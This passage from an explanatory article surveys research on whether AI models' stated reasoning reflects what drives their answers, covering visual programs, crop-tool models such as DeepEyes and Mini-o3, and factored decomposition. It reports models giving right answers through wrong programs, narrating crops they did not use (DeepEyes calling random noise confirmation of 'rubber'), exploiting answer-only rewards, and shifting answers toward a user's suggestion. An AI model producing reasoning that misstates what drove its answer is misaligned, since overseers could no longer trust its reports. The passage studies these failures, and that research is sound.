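The second program's logic is wrong, and the tests show it. The first program expresses the question correctly, but the detector presumably accepts tables of any material as a "plastic table". The tests therefore evaluate a program together with its modules. This helps in choosing a program that works, but it doesn't show which part caused a failure.

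The winning program also has a bug. It goes through the tables one by one, but each time it checks the whole picture for a plastic table instead of checking the table it has just found. A wooden table next to a plastic chair might well make it give the wrong answer. Five pictures were enough to reject two programs that always answered yes, but not to reveal this bug.

Choosing the best of five programs with five tests raised average accuracy over three datasets from 35.1 to 48.7 percent with CodeLlama-7B, and from 41.3 to 50.6 percent with CodeGemma-7B, another open model. The average gain was 11.4 points, but taking the most common answer of the five programs, which requires no tests, gained 6.2 points. Much of the rest is related to crashes, which counted as wrong answers in the main comparison. When the supplement repeats the comparison with a backup model that answers if a program crashes,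 the gain over a single program shrinks to 1.8 points. Accuracy is therefore weak evidence of whether the tests select programs with better logic, and someone has to read the programs to find out.

### What people found when they read the programs

Panagopoulou and colleagues had people inspect 100 of CodeLlama-7B's programs that had answered GQA questions correctly, and their preprint's abstract reports that 33 percent were wrong. The preprint's introduction instead says that only 33 percent were correct, but it adds that 70 percent of the incorrect programs, or 23 percent of the total, would need significant rewriting. Since 23 is 70 percent of 33, not of 67, the abstract's figure is correct. The abstract of the 2025 conference paper also says that 33 percent of the programs were wrong.

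In a second study, two experienced Python programmers graded 100 programs with right answers from the ordinary setup and 100 that ViUniT had selected. The grades ran from 0 for correct to 3 for irrelevant:

| Average grade | Without tests (%) | Selected by tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or better ("fully correct") | 77 | 86 |
| 2 or worse ("incorrect") | 14 | 5 |
| Worse than 2 ("irrelevant", also counted above) | 4 | 0 |

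The label "fully correct" is generous, because a program graded 1 answers the question "but has some issues". The abstract's claim that tests reduce right-for-the-wrong-reason programs by 40 percent matches the drop from 23 to 14 percent in programs outside this top category. With 100 programs in each group, the margin of error on that 9-point difference is about 11 points, so the difference could be due to chance. The drop from 14 to 5 percent is a little more certain, with a margin of error of about 8 points.

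The graders also disagreed a good deal. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement on the exact grade was 0.24 for the ordinary programs and 0.30 for the selected ones. With the grades reduced to two categories, agreement was 0.59 and 0.40. The type of error did change in the expected direction, though. Without tests, the most common fault was wrong logic. Among the selected programs, it was a missing check, such as taking the first item of a list without checking whether the list is empty, and programs with this fault typically still answer correctly.

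Depending on how strictly one counts, between 14 and 33 percent of these right answers came from wrong programs. How often a wrong program gives the right answer also depends on how many programs are wrong in total. With a single program per question, CodeLlama-7B answered 36 percent of the GQA questions correctly. If a third of those correct answers came from wrong programs, then out of 100 questions, 12 got the right answer from a wrong program and 24 from a correct one. The other 64 answers were wrong, some of them because a correct program got bad module outputs. If half of the programs behind those 64 answers were wrong, 12 of the 44 wrong programs gave the right answer, or 27 percent. If all 64 were wrong, it was 12 of 76, or 16 percent.

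Either rate would vary with the type of question. If a wrong program's answer is unrelated to the right one, it has an even chance of being correct on a yes/no question, but it will seldom be correct when the right answer is "giraffe". Wrong programs are therefore most likely to look right on benchmarks that consist entirely of yes/no questions, such as SugarCREPE in the form used here.

### Rewarding tests when a quarter of them are wrong

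Panagopoulou and colleagues also used the tests as a training reward, replacing the right answers that Khan and colleagues had used. A program that passed at least 80 percent of its tests got the full reward, and any other program got a reward equal to the share it passed. Averaged over two models and three datasets, accuracy was 1.3 points higher than with a reward for right answers, and the method needed no answers from the dataset.

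The advantage is small compared with the variation between runs, which was about 5 points on GQA for the models rewarded for right answers. Test rewards did better in five of the six combinations of model and dataset, but did worse by 2.1 points with CodeLlama-7B on Winoground. Test rewards also made programs crash less often, which could account for some of the gain. For CodeGemma-7B, the crash rate fell from 11.7 to 4.7 percent. Nobody graded the programs these models wrote, so the experiment doesn't show whether test rewards reduced the share of spurious ones.

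The quality of the tests may partly explain the modest result. People checked 300 of them and found that only 75 percent had the right expected answer for their picture. The rate was 68 percent on GQA, 75 on Winoground and 82 on SugarCREPE. The most common fault was a missing object, as when the description asked for a plastic table and the generator left it out. A correct program then answers "no" where the test expects "yes", and fails.

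How much this matters is easy to work out for yes/no questions. Suppose that the five tests are independent, that the modules make no mistakes, and that each test has a 75 percent chance of being right. A program that guesses at random passes each test half the time, whether the test is right or not. Its chance of passing at least four is

(5 + 1) / 32 = 0.19

A correct program passes exactly those tests that are right, so its chance is

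5 × 0.75⁴ × 0.25 + 0.75⁵ = 0.63

More than a third of the correct programs would get only part of the reward. At the 68 percent rate found on GQA, about half would get only part. If all the tests were right, every correct program would pass, but a guesser would still pass 19 percent of the time.

Even so, these unreliable tests separate the two kinds of program better than a single right answer does. A correct program is 3.4 times as likely as a guesser to pass at least four of the five tests (63 percent against 19 percent), but only twice as likely to answer one yes/no question correctly. More tests would help. With 15 tests and a pass mark of 11, a correct program passes 69 percent of the time and a guesser 6 percent.

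Real tests are less independent than this. If the image generator can't draw a plastic table, it will probably fail on several of the pictures for that question, and then more tests add little. Wrong programs also don't usually guess at random. ViUniT makes sure that each possible answer comes up at least once, but if four tests expect "yes" and one expects "no", a program that always answers "yes" would still pass four out of five.

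On the tasks that match captions to images, Panagopoulou and colleagues noticed that some programs answered correctly but failed their tests. They inspected 40 of these programs and judged 65 percent unreliable despite their correct answers. The other 35 percent were apparently good programs that the tests had wrongly rejected.

### Better writers and more examples

The programs in these studies came from 7-billion-parameter models that were already modest when the work appeared. Current controllers write much better code, so a rate of 33 percent would be a poor guess for them. In Gupta and Kembhavi's inspection of VisProg, wrong programs were the largest source of error on GQA. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* reports a similar inspection of 100 examples from each of three datasets, which found very few wrong programs. Most errors came from the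 vision models.

So spurious programs have probably become rarer too. But the purpose of these inspections was to find the causes of errors, and a wrong program that gives the right answer doesn't show up as an error. To count such programs, someone would have to read the programs that gave right answers, as the graders of ViUniT's programs did.

Another approach is to write fewer programs and test each on more examples. In *VisualCoding* (2026), a language model develops one program for a whole family of related tasks, and the system runs it on many labelled training examples. The model gets back the results, including errors and intermediate images, so that it can revise the program. A further rule decides which of the program's answers to accept, and this rule must reach a minimum precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) on a minimum number of examples. Suppose the minimums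 were 90 percent and 20 examples, which are invented figures. A program that guessed on yes/no questions would get at least 18 of 20 right only about once in 5,000 tries, whereas it would get a single question right half the time.

The real chance is higher, because the system searches for a rule that accepts as many answers as possible, and it can find a set of examples that a poor program got right by luck. *VisualCoding* therefore includes a check that leaves out one task at a time, refits the rule on the others, and measures the rule's precision on the task left out. The program stays the same throughout, so the check tests the rule for accepting answers but not the way the program was developed.

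Using many examples protects well against a wrong program that gets the right answers by luck, but less well against one that uses a shortcut that works on all of them. If every car in the labelled street photographs were red, a program that counted all the cars would give the same answers as one that counted only the red ones, however many photographs there were.

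## Do models that call tools use what the tools return?

A tool-calling model can always answer without using what the tool returns, because it receives the picture along with the question. In a module network, information leaked less directly, such as through a word vector. The tool-calling model DeepEyes keeps the question, the original photograph, its own reasoning and every crop in one context. Suppose someone asks for the color of the car at the far end of the street, and the model zooms in there and answers "red". The answer may come from the crop, the original photograph or a guess, and the record of steps looks the same in all three cases.

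A crop can help because these models take in a large photograph with limited detail, so a distant car may be blurry in the full image but sharp in the crop. To find out whether the answer depends on the crop, someone has to change the crop and check whether the answer changes.

### Replacing the crop

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) did this with six open models in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*. They begin with a causal graph of five things: the image, the question, the tool call, the crop that comes back, and the answer. One arrow runs from the image and question straight to the answer, which is how a model answers without tools. A longer path runs from the image and question to the call, then to the crop, then to the answer, and this is the path a reader of the steps would assume. Another arrow runs from the call straight to the answer, because writing the call can shift the answer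 whatever comes back. For example, asking to zoom in on a car may make the model more confident in a color it had already guessed.

The broadest intervention removes the tool by giving the same model a prompt that doesn't mention tools. The difference in accuracy measures the overall effect of tool use. Another intervention lets the model call the tool as usual, but replaces every crop the tool returns with one of the same shape from a random place in the image. The model can react to the wrong crop, for instance by asking for another. The narrowest intervention replaces a single crop and keeps everything before it fixed, to measure how the model's preference among the answer options changes.

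The table shows the first two on V*, a set of 191 multiple-choice questions about small details in large photographs. Mini-o3 is an open model built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, not an OpenAI product. The last column comes from a follow-up run in which the model had to answer once it had used up its 12 calls.

| Model | No tools (%) | Tools (%) | Random crops (%) | Random crops, answer forced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
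| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 | |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 | |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | 73.0 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 36.6 |

DeepEyes did equally well with the right crops, random crops and no crops. Thyme's result looks similar but is weaker evidence, because in these runs Thyme called a tool on only about one question in ten, which left few tool outputs to replace.

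Pixel Reasoner lost only 2.1 points. Mini-o3 and the two Qwen3-VL models were affected much more, with Mini-o3 losing 64.2 points and Qwen3-VL-8B losing 60.7. Their reasoning traces often included statements that the crop didn't match the request, and they kept requesting new crops. Mini-o3's average rose from 2.1 calls per question to 9.1, and it reached the limit in 84.8 percent of runs, often without giving an answer. Forcing an answer recovered most of the loss for the two Qwen models but only 13 of the 64.2 points for Mini-o3.

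The crops clearly affect these models' answers, but a large drop in accuracy when they are replaced doesn't show that the models needed them. Mini-o3 answers 82.3 percent of the questions correctly without tools, but only 36.6 percent after a series of random crops. Missing evidence alone can't explain that difference, because the run without tools had no crops. The random crops must also have misled the model or disrupted its reasoning. The effect also depends on what replaces the crops. When Qwen3-VL-8B received black images instead of random crops, its accuracy fell only to 61.8 percent. In one such run, it treated the black image as a technical fault and answered from the original photograph.

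DeepEyes and Mini-o3 responded differently to wrong images when asked what a glove was made of. DeepEyes first wrote that rubber was a common material for such gloves and asked for a closer view "to confirm its material". The researchers returned random noise instead. DeepEyes then wrote that the glove "is indeed made of a flexible material" and answered rubber. Mini-o3 was given a random crop, wrote that it seemed to have missed the glove, and selected another region.

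### How much of the benefit comes from the picture?

Accuracy only registers a crop that turns a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. To detect smaller effects, Wang and colleagues stop the model at a given point, add the marker that introduces its answer, and read off the probabilities of the answer options. The right answer's lead is

g = P(right option) − P(strongest wrong option)

and ranges from −1 to 1. They measure it before the call, after the real crop, and after an irrelevant crop from elsewhere in the same image. Visual Evidence Gain is the difference between the two increases:

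VEG = (g_real − g_before) − (g_irrelevant − g_before)

Suppose, using invented figures, that the right answer leads by 0.3 before the call, by 0.8 after the real crop and by 0.7 after an irrelevant one. The real crop seems to have added 0.5, but the irrelevant one added 0.4, so the content of the real crop contributed only 0.1. The lead before the call cancels out of the formula, but writing out both increases shows how much of the apparent benefit appears without the right evidence.

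| Model | Increase after the real crop | Increase after an irrelevant crop | Visual Evidence Gain | Calls with a gain within 0.01 of zero (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.412 | 0.359 | 0.053 | 81 |
| Mini-o3 | 0.113 | 0.051 | 0.063 | 29 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.198 | 56 |

DeepEyes still gets 87 percent of its increase on V* when the crop is irrelevant. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the call itself. Some of it may come from the method, in which the model has to give its first answer just as it is about to ask for a crop, and its second when it would normally answer anyway. But the method doesn't always produce such an effect, since Qwen3-VL-8B gained almost nothing from irrelevant crops.

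Qwen3-VL-8B uses crops well when they can help. If the right answer's lead was 0.95 or less before the call, the crop increased it by an average of 0.55. But in 64 percent of the model's calls, the lead was already above 0.95, so the crop could add almost nothing.

Wang and colleagues then sorted whole runs into four groups. In the first, the model made no calls. In the second, either the answer was already settled before the first call (a lead above 0.95), or no crop raised the right answer's lead by at least 0.01 more than an irrelevant crop did. In the third, a crop helped, but the model kept calling after the answer was settled or until it had no calls left. They counted the fourth group, all the remaining runs, as good tool use.

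| Model | No call (%) | Settled before the call, or no gain from any crop (%) | Gain, but too many calls (%) | Good use (%) | Points gained with tools | Points from good use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 19.4 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.1 | 58.6 | 4.2 | 24.1 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2 | 70.7 | 3.1 | 20.9 | 6.9 | 7.6 |
| Mini-o3 | 10.5 | 34.6 | 9.9 | 45.0 | 5.5 | 3.3 |

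In 34.6 to 72.8 percent of runs, depending on the model, the crop contributed nothing measurable or came after the answer was settled. The reasoning before the call supports this grouping, because it shows that the model had already committed to the final answer in about 58 percent of these runs, compared with about 28 percent of the runs with good use.

Most of the accuracy gained with tools came from the runs with good use. This is partly true by definition, because a run counts as good use only if a crop moved the model toward the right answer. Under the same rule, runs in which a crop misled the model count as having no gain, even though the crop affected the answer. This can't affect the results for Qwen3-VL-8B much, because it answered only 9 percent of the questions wrongly.

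A model that has already settled on an answer might also change it if a crop contradicted it. People often check things they are already sure of, and the check is worthwhile if they would change their minds. An irrelevant crop can't test this, because it shows neither a red car nor a green one. It does show that the answer didn't come from the crop, whereas a reader who takes the steps as an explanation would think it did.

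### What training with a tool teaches

In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, on about 15,000 questions with a crop tool, rewarding only correct final answers. Only Qwen3-VL-8B had earlier training with this tool. At 21 points during training, they tested each model with and without the tool on six sets of questions.

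The gap between the two scores can hide a lot, because a tool may rescue some answers and spoil others. Ma and colleagues therefore split the questions into those the model gets wrong without the tool ("fail") and those it gets right ("succ"). The gap G is then exactly

G = P(fail) · P(call | fail) · P(right | call, fail)
 + P(fail) · P(no call | fail) · P(right | no call, fail)
 − P(succ) · P(call | succ) · P(wrong | call, succ)
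 − P(succ) · P(no call | succ) · P(wrong | no call, succ)

The first two lines are gains and the last two are harms. The lines without a call are there because offering a tool changes the prompt, which can change the answer even if the model never calls the tool.

In an invented example, a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly without a tool. When it has the tool, it corrects 8 of its 40 wrong answers, 6 by calling the tool and 2 without a call. It also gets 4 of the 60 it had right wrong, 3 after calling the tool and 1 without a call. The gap in accuracy is 6 + 2 − 3 − 1 = 4 points. A model that corrected 4 answers by calling the tool and got no new ones wrong would have the same gap, though it would be using the tool quite differently.

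In the actual experiments, over 70 percent of the change in accuracy during training also appeared when the models had no tool. This measure adds up the size of the changes throughout training, regardless of direction. The tool's own share was 30 percent for Qwen2.5-VL and 22 percent for Qwen3-VL. For Qwen3-VL, the tool's effect was negative because accuracy without the tool improved faster than accuracy with it.

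The harm from calls shrank steadily in both models. The gains rose early and then leveled off in Qwen2.5-VL, and fell in Qwen3-VL. This was partly because the models got fewer questions wrong without the tool. But even on the questions they still got wrong without it, Ma and colleagues found that calls had become hardly any better at correcting the answers. They conclude that the models learn to use the tool without harm but not to master it.

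Training on the questions evidently improved the models, and being able to crop images during training made almost no difference. When tested without tools, Qwen2.5-VL scored 64.4 percent after training without the cropping tool and 63.6 percent after training with it. Qwen3-VL scored 67.8 and 68.1 percent, respectively.

When a tool call corrected a wrong answer, however, the model had usually used the tool sensibly. Two doctoral students and Google's Gemini-3-Pro examined all 269 such cases at the end of training. They judged that the model had cropped what a person would crop in 63.4 percent of the cases for Qwen2.5-VL and 93.0 percent for Qwen3-VL. A case counted only if the students and Gemini agreed.

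The failures were more varied. Ma and colleagues looked at questions that Qwen2.5-VL got wrong without the tool, both before and after training, and also got wrong with it. In a sample of 100 where the model didn't call the tool, they thought it should have done so in 82. In the 99 where it did call the tool, it cropped the wrong place 52 times. In another 37, the crop showed enough to answer the question but the model still answered wrongly, so a good crop doesn't guarantee that the model will use it.

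### Why sensible crops and idle crops can both be common

The 93 percent from Ma and colleagues doesn't conflict with the 70.7 percent of Qwen3-VL-8B runs in which Wang and colleagues found no benefit from the crop, because the two figures describe different sets of questions. The 93 percent covers only answers that the tool rescued. For Qwen3-VL, these were 187 of about 2,300 questions in the six test sets, or roughly 8 percent. The 70.7 percent covers every run on V*, and most of those runs ended in an answer the model could have given without a tool.

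The two studies suggest that a fairly small number of crops affect the model's answer, and that many others accompany answers the model would have given anyway. Each study also measures something the other can't. When the model is right both with and without the tool, the accounting of Ma and colleagues can't show whether the crop mattered. The replacement test can, and it shows that Mini-o3's answers can depend heavily on its crops even though having the tool adds only 5.5 points.

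Other work from 2026 has similar findings. In *Thinking Once Is Enough* (2026), Yang, Zhu and Huang report that removing the intermediate images from several models often changed their scores very little, though they warn that this doesn't make such images useless. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) examined two trained agents on four families of tasks and found little evidence that tools consistently let them solve more questions. The agents made many of their calls on questions they also solved without tools.

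*Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* (2026) went further and removed the returned images during training, while keeping the text of the tool calls. Models trained this way did as well on average as models that received the images, which led by at most about one point on any single benchmark. Much of the benefit may therefore come from writing the call, perhaps because naming a region and a reason for choosing it works like any other step of written reasoning. This is compatible with Mini-o3's collapse, because a model can learn to do without returned images, but one that has learned to rely on them may fail badly when they don't match its requests.

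### Rewarding crops that show the right thing

One remedy is to reward the model for cropping the right place. Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeV*, first checked how often existing models did so. When DeepEyes answered a V* question correctly, at least one of its crops showed something the question asked about in 57 percent of cases. For Pixel Reasoner it was 43 percent. They then trained their own model, CodeV, with the reward

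R = λ_acc · r_acc + λ_tool · r_tool

where r_acc is for the answer and r_tool is the average score of the tool calls. A larger vision-language model gives these scores. It receives the question and the crop but not CodeV's reasoning, and judges whether the crop provides useful evidence. The answer keeps the larger weight, so that the model doesn't neglect it to collect good crops.

CodeV and DeepEyes both answered 84.8 percent of the V* questions correctly, but CodeV gave a correct answer with a relevant crop on 68.0 percent of the questions, compared with 49.7 percent for DeepEyes. On HR-Bench 8K, which uses much larger images, CodeV answered 71.3 percent of the questions correctly, but gave a correct answer with a relevant crop on 13.3 percent of them. Even after this training, more than four out of five of its correct answers on HR-Bench 8K came without a relevant crop.

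Hou and colleagues also tested whether the crops mattered. On V*, they masked every returned image, replaced it with noise or a random crop, or removed it. CodeV's written reasoning changed in 79 to 90 percent of cases, but its final answer changed in only 8 to 10 percent. For DeepEyes, the answer changed in about 5 percent. The researchers take this as evidence that CodeV genuinely relies on its tools. The results support that claim for the reasoning, but the final answer usually stayed the same, and the researchers observed that the model often fell back on reasoning in text or answered directly. The reward made the crops much more relevant but made the answer only slightly more dependent on them.

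Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *FaithEyes*, let the model judge its own crops. After each call, the same model receives the question and the new image under a separate prompt, and decides whether the image is helpful and why. A helpful image goes back into the main context with this verdict. An unhelpful one is dropped, and only the verdict goes back, so the model can try another region or return to the original image. The verdicts also determine the tool reward:

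r_tool = 1 − (failed calls + unhelpful calls) / all calls

A much larger model with a different prompt did the final evaluation, which matters because a model rewarded based on its own grades may grade leniently. Among correctly answered HR-Bench 8K questions with crops, the larger model found a helpful crop in 53.1 percent of runs, even when the unhelpful images stayed in. The figure was 4.6 percent when the verdicts were left out of the context and had no effect on the reward. Removing only the effect on the reward lowered it to 9.8 percent, and removing only the verdicts from the context lowered it to 15.7 percent, so the method needs both parts. Average accuracy on perception tests rose much less, from 76.1 to 79.4 percent.

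All this concerns relevance. The nearest thing to a test of dependence is an analysis of attention, the weights that govern how much each part of the context contributes as the model writes. With the verdicts added, the model gave more weight to helpful images and less to unhelpful ones when answering. Wang, Xing and colleagues say this isn't evidence that the answer strongly depends on the crops, since images of every kind received far less weight than text. Adding the verdict also means that if its explanation mentions that the glove is rubber, the model can copy the answer from there, though a reader could see this happening.

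### Choosing questions that need a closer look

In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported a surprising weakness in CodeV. They replaced a model's first crop on V* with either one that showed the target or a random one that didn't, and checked whether the model's next reasoning step described the crop correctly. FaithTwI is their own model, and the last two rows are versions of it with parts of the training left out.

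| Model | Called a visible target missing (%) | Called a missing target visible (%) | Correct overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.6 | 98.8 | 50.0 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 2.3 | 56.9 | 70.8 |
| CodeV | 87.9 | 0.7 | 55.2 |
| FaithTwI | 8.7 | 2.2 | 94.5 |
| FaithTwI without data selection or the reward for skipping the tool | 8.9 | 7.4 | 91.9 |
| FaithTwI without worked examples | 0.0 | 96.3 | 51.9 |

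DeepEyes wrote that it could see the target almost regardless of what the crop showed, and CodeV usually wrote that it couldn't, so neither model's descriptions carried much information about the crop. Rewarding CodeV for finding the right place had evidently not taught it to recognize what was there. A language model judged these descriptions, and its judgments on the replaced images agreed with human labels 95.6 percent of the time.

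DeepEyes may make errors because it often settles on an answer before its first crop. In 83.7 percent of the questions, its reasoning up to that point already contained the answer it finally gave. Pixel Reasoner and CodeV seldom settled on an answer so early, so their errors must have another cause.

Zhao and colleagues suspected the training questions. If a model can answer a question from the whole image, it can earn the reward while ignoring the crop, and as training improves the model, this becomes true of more and more questions. Their method therefore keeps checking which questions still benefit from a closer look. The current model answers each one several times with the image I alone and several times with the right crop V⁺ added, and the question is used for training only if

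accuracy(I, V⁺) − accuracy(I) ≥ δ

where δ is a minimum improvement. To find enough candidates, they generated questions about objects no larger than 64 by 64 pixels in big photographs. Only 22.6 percent of those they checked passed. They also rewarded the model for answering without the tool when it could do so reliably, and included questions with the evidence blurred or covered, where the right response is that nobody can tell.

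The resulting model benefits from its tool. On HR-Bench 8K it scored 77.3 percent with the tool and 71.5 percent without it. In the same researchers' tests, CodeV scored 69.4 percent with its tool and 68.2 percent without it. This is better evidence of useful tool calls than relevant crops alone would be. But the gain may not come entirely from the returned images, because the experiments that removed them in training suggest that writing a call can help by itself. Zhao and colleagues note that their recognition scores measure the first response after a crop, not the crop's effect on the final answer. To measure that effect, they would have to replace all the crops throughout a run and compare the final answers.

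The last two rows of the table also raise a doubt about the explanation. Before reinforcement learning, FaithTwI was trained on 1,000 worked examples in which the reasoning after every crop describes what it shows and states whether the target is visible. The recognition test measures this same skill. Without the examples, the model called a missing target visible 96.3 percent of the time, even when trained on the selected questions. With the examples but without selection or the extra reward, it was right about the crop in 91.9 percent of cases. On this test, then, the worked examples accounted for most of the improvement, and selecting the right questions was not enough on its own.

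### Is the reward to blame?

Most of these researchers think that training that rewards only the final answer is at least part of the cause. As with module networks, a run that ignores the crop gets the same reward as one that uses it if both end in the right answer. Wang, Peng and colleagues call this explanation a hypothesis and say that testing it would require matched training runs that differ only in the reward.

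Some evidence fits it well. When Zhao and colleagues repeated DeepEyes's training, the model's accuracy on V* without tools rose from 71.9 to 83.3 percent. Meanwhile, the share of target-free crops in which it reported seeing the target rose from 51.7 to 100 percent. So as the model got better at answering without the crop, its reports stopped indicating whether the crop contained the target. But the fact that both changes happened during training doesn't show that one caused the other.

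DeepEyes was also trained with a crop bonus, not on outcomes alone, and that bonus may be why it keeps making useless calls. When Hou and colleagues rewarded only accuracy, their model eventually stopped using its tool and reasoned in text. Calls also fell almost to zero when Wang, Xing and colleagues gave their tool reward only for correct answers. A model that stops calling a tool it doesn't need at least doesn't present misleading steps. But Ma and colleagues' models kept calling tools without a bonus, so the result must also depend on the starting model and the questions.

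The experiments with *CodeV* and *FaithEyes* come closest to the matched runs needed to test the hypothesis. They show that changing the reward changes which crops a model requests, but none compares how much the final answer depends on the crops under different rewards. That dependence is the part of the hypothesis that matters for reading the steps as an explanation.

### Beyond small models and crops

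The models in the replacement tests have 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the same model can behave differently from one test to another. Thyme made about 0.1 calls per V* question in the tests by Wang, Peng and colleagues, but 1.0 in those by Wang, Xing and colleagues. Any figure for how often a model uses its crops therefore applies only to the prompt and setup used to measure it.

Larger models can answer more questions from the whole image, which would make more of their crops unnecessary, but they may also be better at judging when to look closer. Wang, Peng and colleagues could not test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini because measuring Visual Evidence Gain requires the probabilities behind an answer and a way to replace a crop partway through, and the company exposes neither. A developer who supplies a closed model with its crop tool could still replace the crops and compare final answers, since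 that test doesn't require the probabilities.

Models may use other tools differently, because those tools can return information the model doesn't have. A crop comes from a picture the model already has, so the model can also draw on the original. A search engine can return this morning's news, which the model can't have learned in training, and a Python interpreter can return the product of two seven-digit numbers, which a model can seldom work out without a tool. Answers to such questions should depend much more on what the tool returns. But a search agent asked for the capital of France doesn't need the search, just as a visual model sometimes doesn't need the crop. Hou and colleagues compare visual models to web agents that send superficial queries and largely ignore the results.

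## Does answering subquestions separately make the answer depend on them?

A model that has the whole photograph can ignore a crop of it. Factored decomposition guards against a similar problem in text by hiding the original question from the calls that answer the subquestions. In an example from Radhakrishnan and colleagues, the original question is "Was the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore?" The controller reads it and writes two subquestions, asking when each band was formed. One call receives only the subquestion about The Shins and answers 1996. Another receives only the one about Paramore and answers 2004. The final call receives the original question with both subquestions and their answers, and replies "yes".

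If M is the language model, q the original question and qᵢ a subquestion, the calls are

aᵢ = M(qᵢ)

y = M(q, q₁, a₁, …, qₙ, aₙ)

The original question can affect a subanswer aᵢ only through the wording of qᵢ. Suppose the user had added that they think the answer is "no". A model that reasons in one context could date The Shins to 2006 to match that opinion. The opinion couldn't influence a separate call this way, because the call's context includes neither the comparison nor what the user thinks.

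Information can still leak in two places. The controller has read the user's remark and can pass it on through a leading subquestion, such as "Why did The Shins form only after Paramore?" And because the second formula includes q, the final call can receive the dates 1996 and 2004 and still answer "no", or answer "yes" from memory without using either date. Separate calls help keep the expected conclusion from influencing the subanswers, but the final answer may still not depend on them.

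### Two older lines of work

In 2018 Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought, a research organization, described the factored cognition hypothesis, which holds that tasks can be divided into small and mostly independent subtasks. Ought later released a software library for writing these divisions as programs that call language models. In 2023 Reppert and colleagues studied iterated decomposition, in which a person helps divide the task so that people can supervise the reasoning as well as the result.

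Tushar Khot and colleagues arrived at a similar design starting from module networks. In their Text Modular Networks (2020), modules exchanged questions and answers in plain language, so an existing question-answering model or a calculator could serve as a module. In Decomposed Prompting (2022), the controller was a prompted language model that passed each subtask to another prompt, a trained model or ordinary code. Much of the work on splitting up questions aimed to improve performance, but Radhakrishnan and colleagues asked whether splitting them up also makes the stated reasoning more faithful.

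### Cutting the reasoning short and adding mistakes

The experiment used an assistant built on the same base model as Claude 1.3, a 2023 Anthropic model. The assistant was given 300 questions from each of four multiple-choice tasks. Questions in HotpotQA and StrategyQA require several facts each, and in this experiment they had only two answer options. OpenBookQA covers elementary science, and TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions.

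The study compared ordinary chain-of-thought prompting with two methods that split up the question. In chain-of-thought decomposition, the model writes subquestions and subanswers in one context, so each subanswer can draw on the whole question. Factored decomposition has nearly the same format but answers the subquestions in separate calls, so comparing the two decomposition methods comes close to isolating the effect of answering subquestions separately.

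The researchers then changed the reasoning that came before the final answer. In one test, they cut it off after each step in turn, starting with no steps, and checked whether the model gave the same answer as it did with all its steps. In another, the model rewrote one step to include a mistake and regenerated everything after it. A model that relies on its steps should often change its answer in these tests.

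Two more tests check for influences that the reasoning doesn't mention. In one, the user says they think a wrong option is correct. In the other, every worked example in the prompt has (A) as its answer, and the researchers count only questions whose right answer isn't (A).

| Measure | Examples only, no reasoning | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
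| Accuracy (%) | 79.7 | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by a mistake in one step (%) | | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer (points) | −16.6 | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |
| Change in accuracy when every example has the answer (A) (points) | −7.1 | −1.2 | −2.8 | +2.1 |

The sensitivity score in the second row is roughly the percentage of answers that differ from the final one, averaged over all the points where the reasoning can stop. The three ways of reasoning do not differ clearly in the last row, and the researchers suspect the small gain is noise.

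Factored decomposition did best in the other tests, but how much separation contributed depended on the test. In the test with added mistakes, most of the improvement comes from the format. Writing subquestions in one context raises the share of changed answers from 9.6 to 28.7 percent, and answering them in separate calls adds only another 4.9 points. When the reasoning is cut short, nearly the whole gain comes from separation.

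The test with a suggested wrong answer gives the best evidence for separation, because separate calls are meant to keep such a suggestion from influencing the answers to subquestions. The suggestion lowered accuracy by 29.1 points when the model answered subquestions in one context, a larger loss than with ordinary chain of thought. The loss was only 9.2 points when the model answered them separately, a method called factored decomposition. Subtracting each method's loss from its normal accuracy leaves factored decomposition at 72.6 percent and chain of thought at 64.7 percent, although chain of thought is more accurate on neutral questions.

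The suggestion is part of the question, so both the controller and the final call still receive it. It could influence the answer through either one, which is consistent with the remaining loss of 9.2 points. The test can't show whether the controller wrote slanted subquestions or the final call disregarded good subanswers.

It is also hard to tell how much dependence a figure of 33.6 percent represents, because some mistakes are in unimportant steps and shouldn't change the answer. But Radhakrishnan and colleagues judged that over two-thirds of the altered reasoning contained errors that almost certainly should change it. If that estimate holds for factored decomposition, the model kept its answer in about half or more of the cases where the answer should have changed.

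The model often didn't need the subanswers. When it was shown worked examples and answered without reasoning first, it got 79.7 percent of the questions right, 2.1 points below its score with factored decomposition. Half of the questions also had just two options, so if the model guessed in the final call, it would often repeat its earlier answer by chance.

### When a subquestion lacks its context

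Separating the calls also reduced accuracy. Answering the subquestions in one context scored almost as well as chain of thought, but answering them separately scored another 3.8 points lower. One likely reason is that the controller sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense without the original question, as if the call about Paramore had received only "When was the other band formed?" It sometimes repeated such a question without rewording it, and again got no answer.

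In other cases the subanswers supported more than one option, and the final call still chose the right one. This helps accuracy, but the steps don't explain why the final call chose that option.

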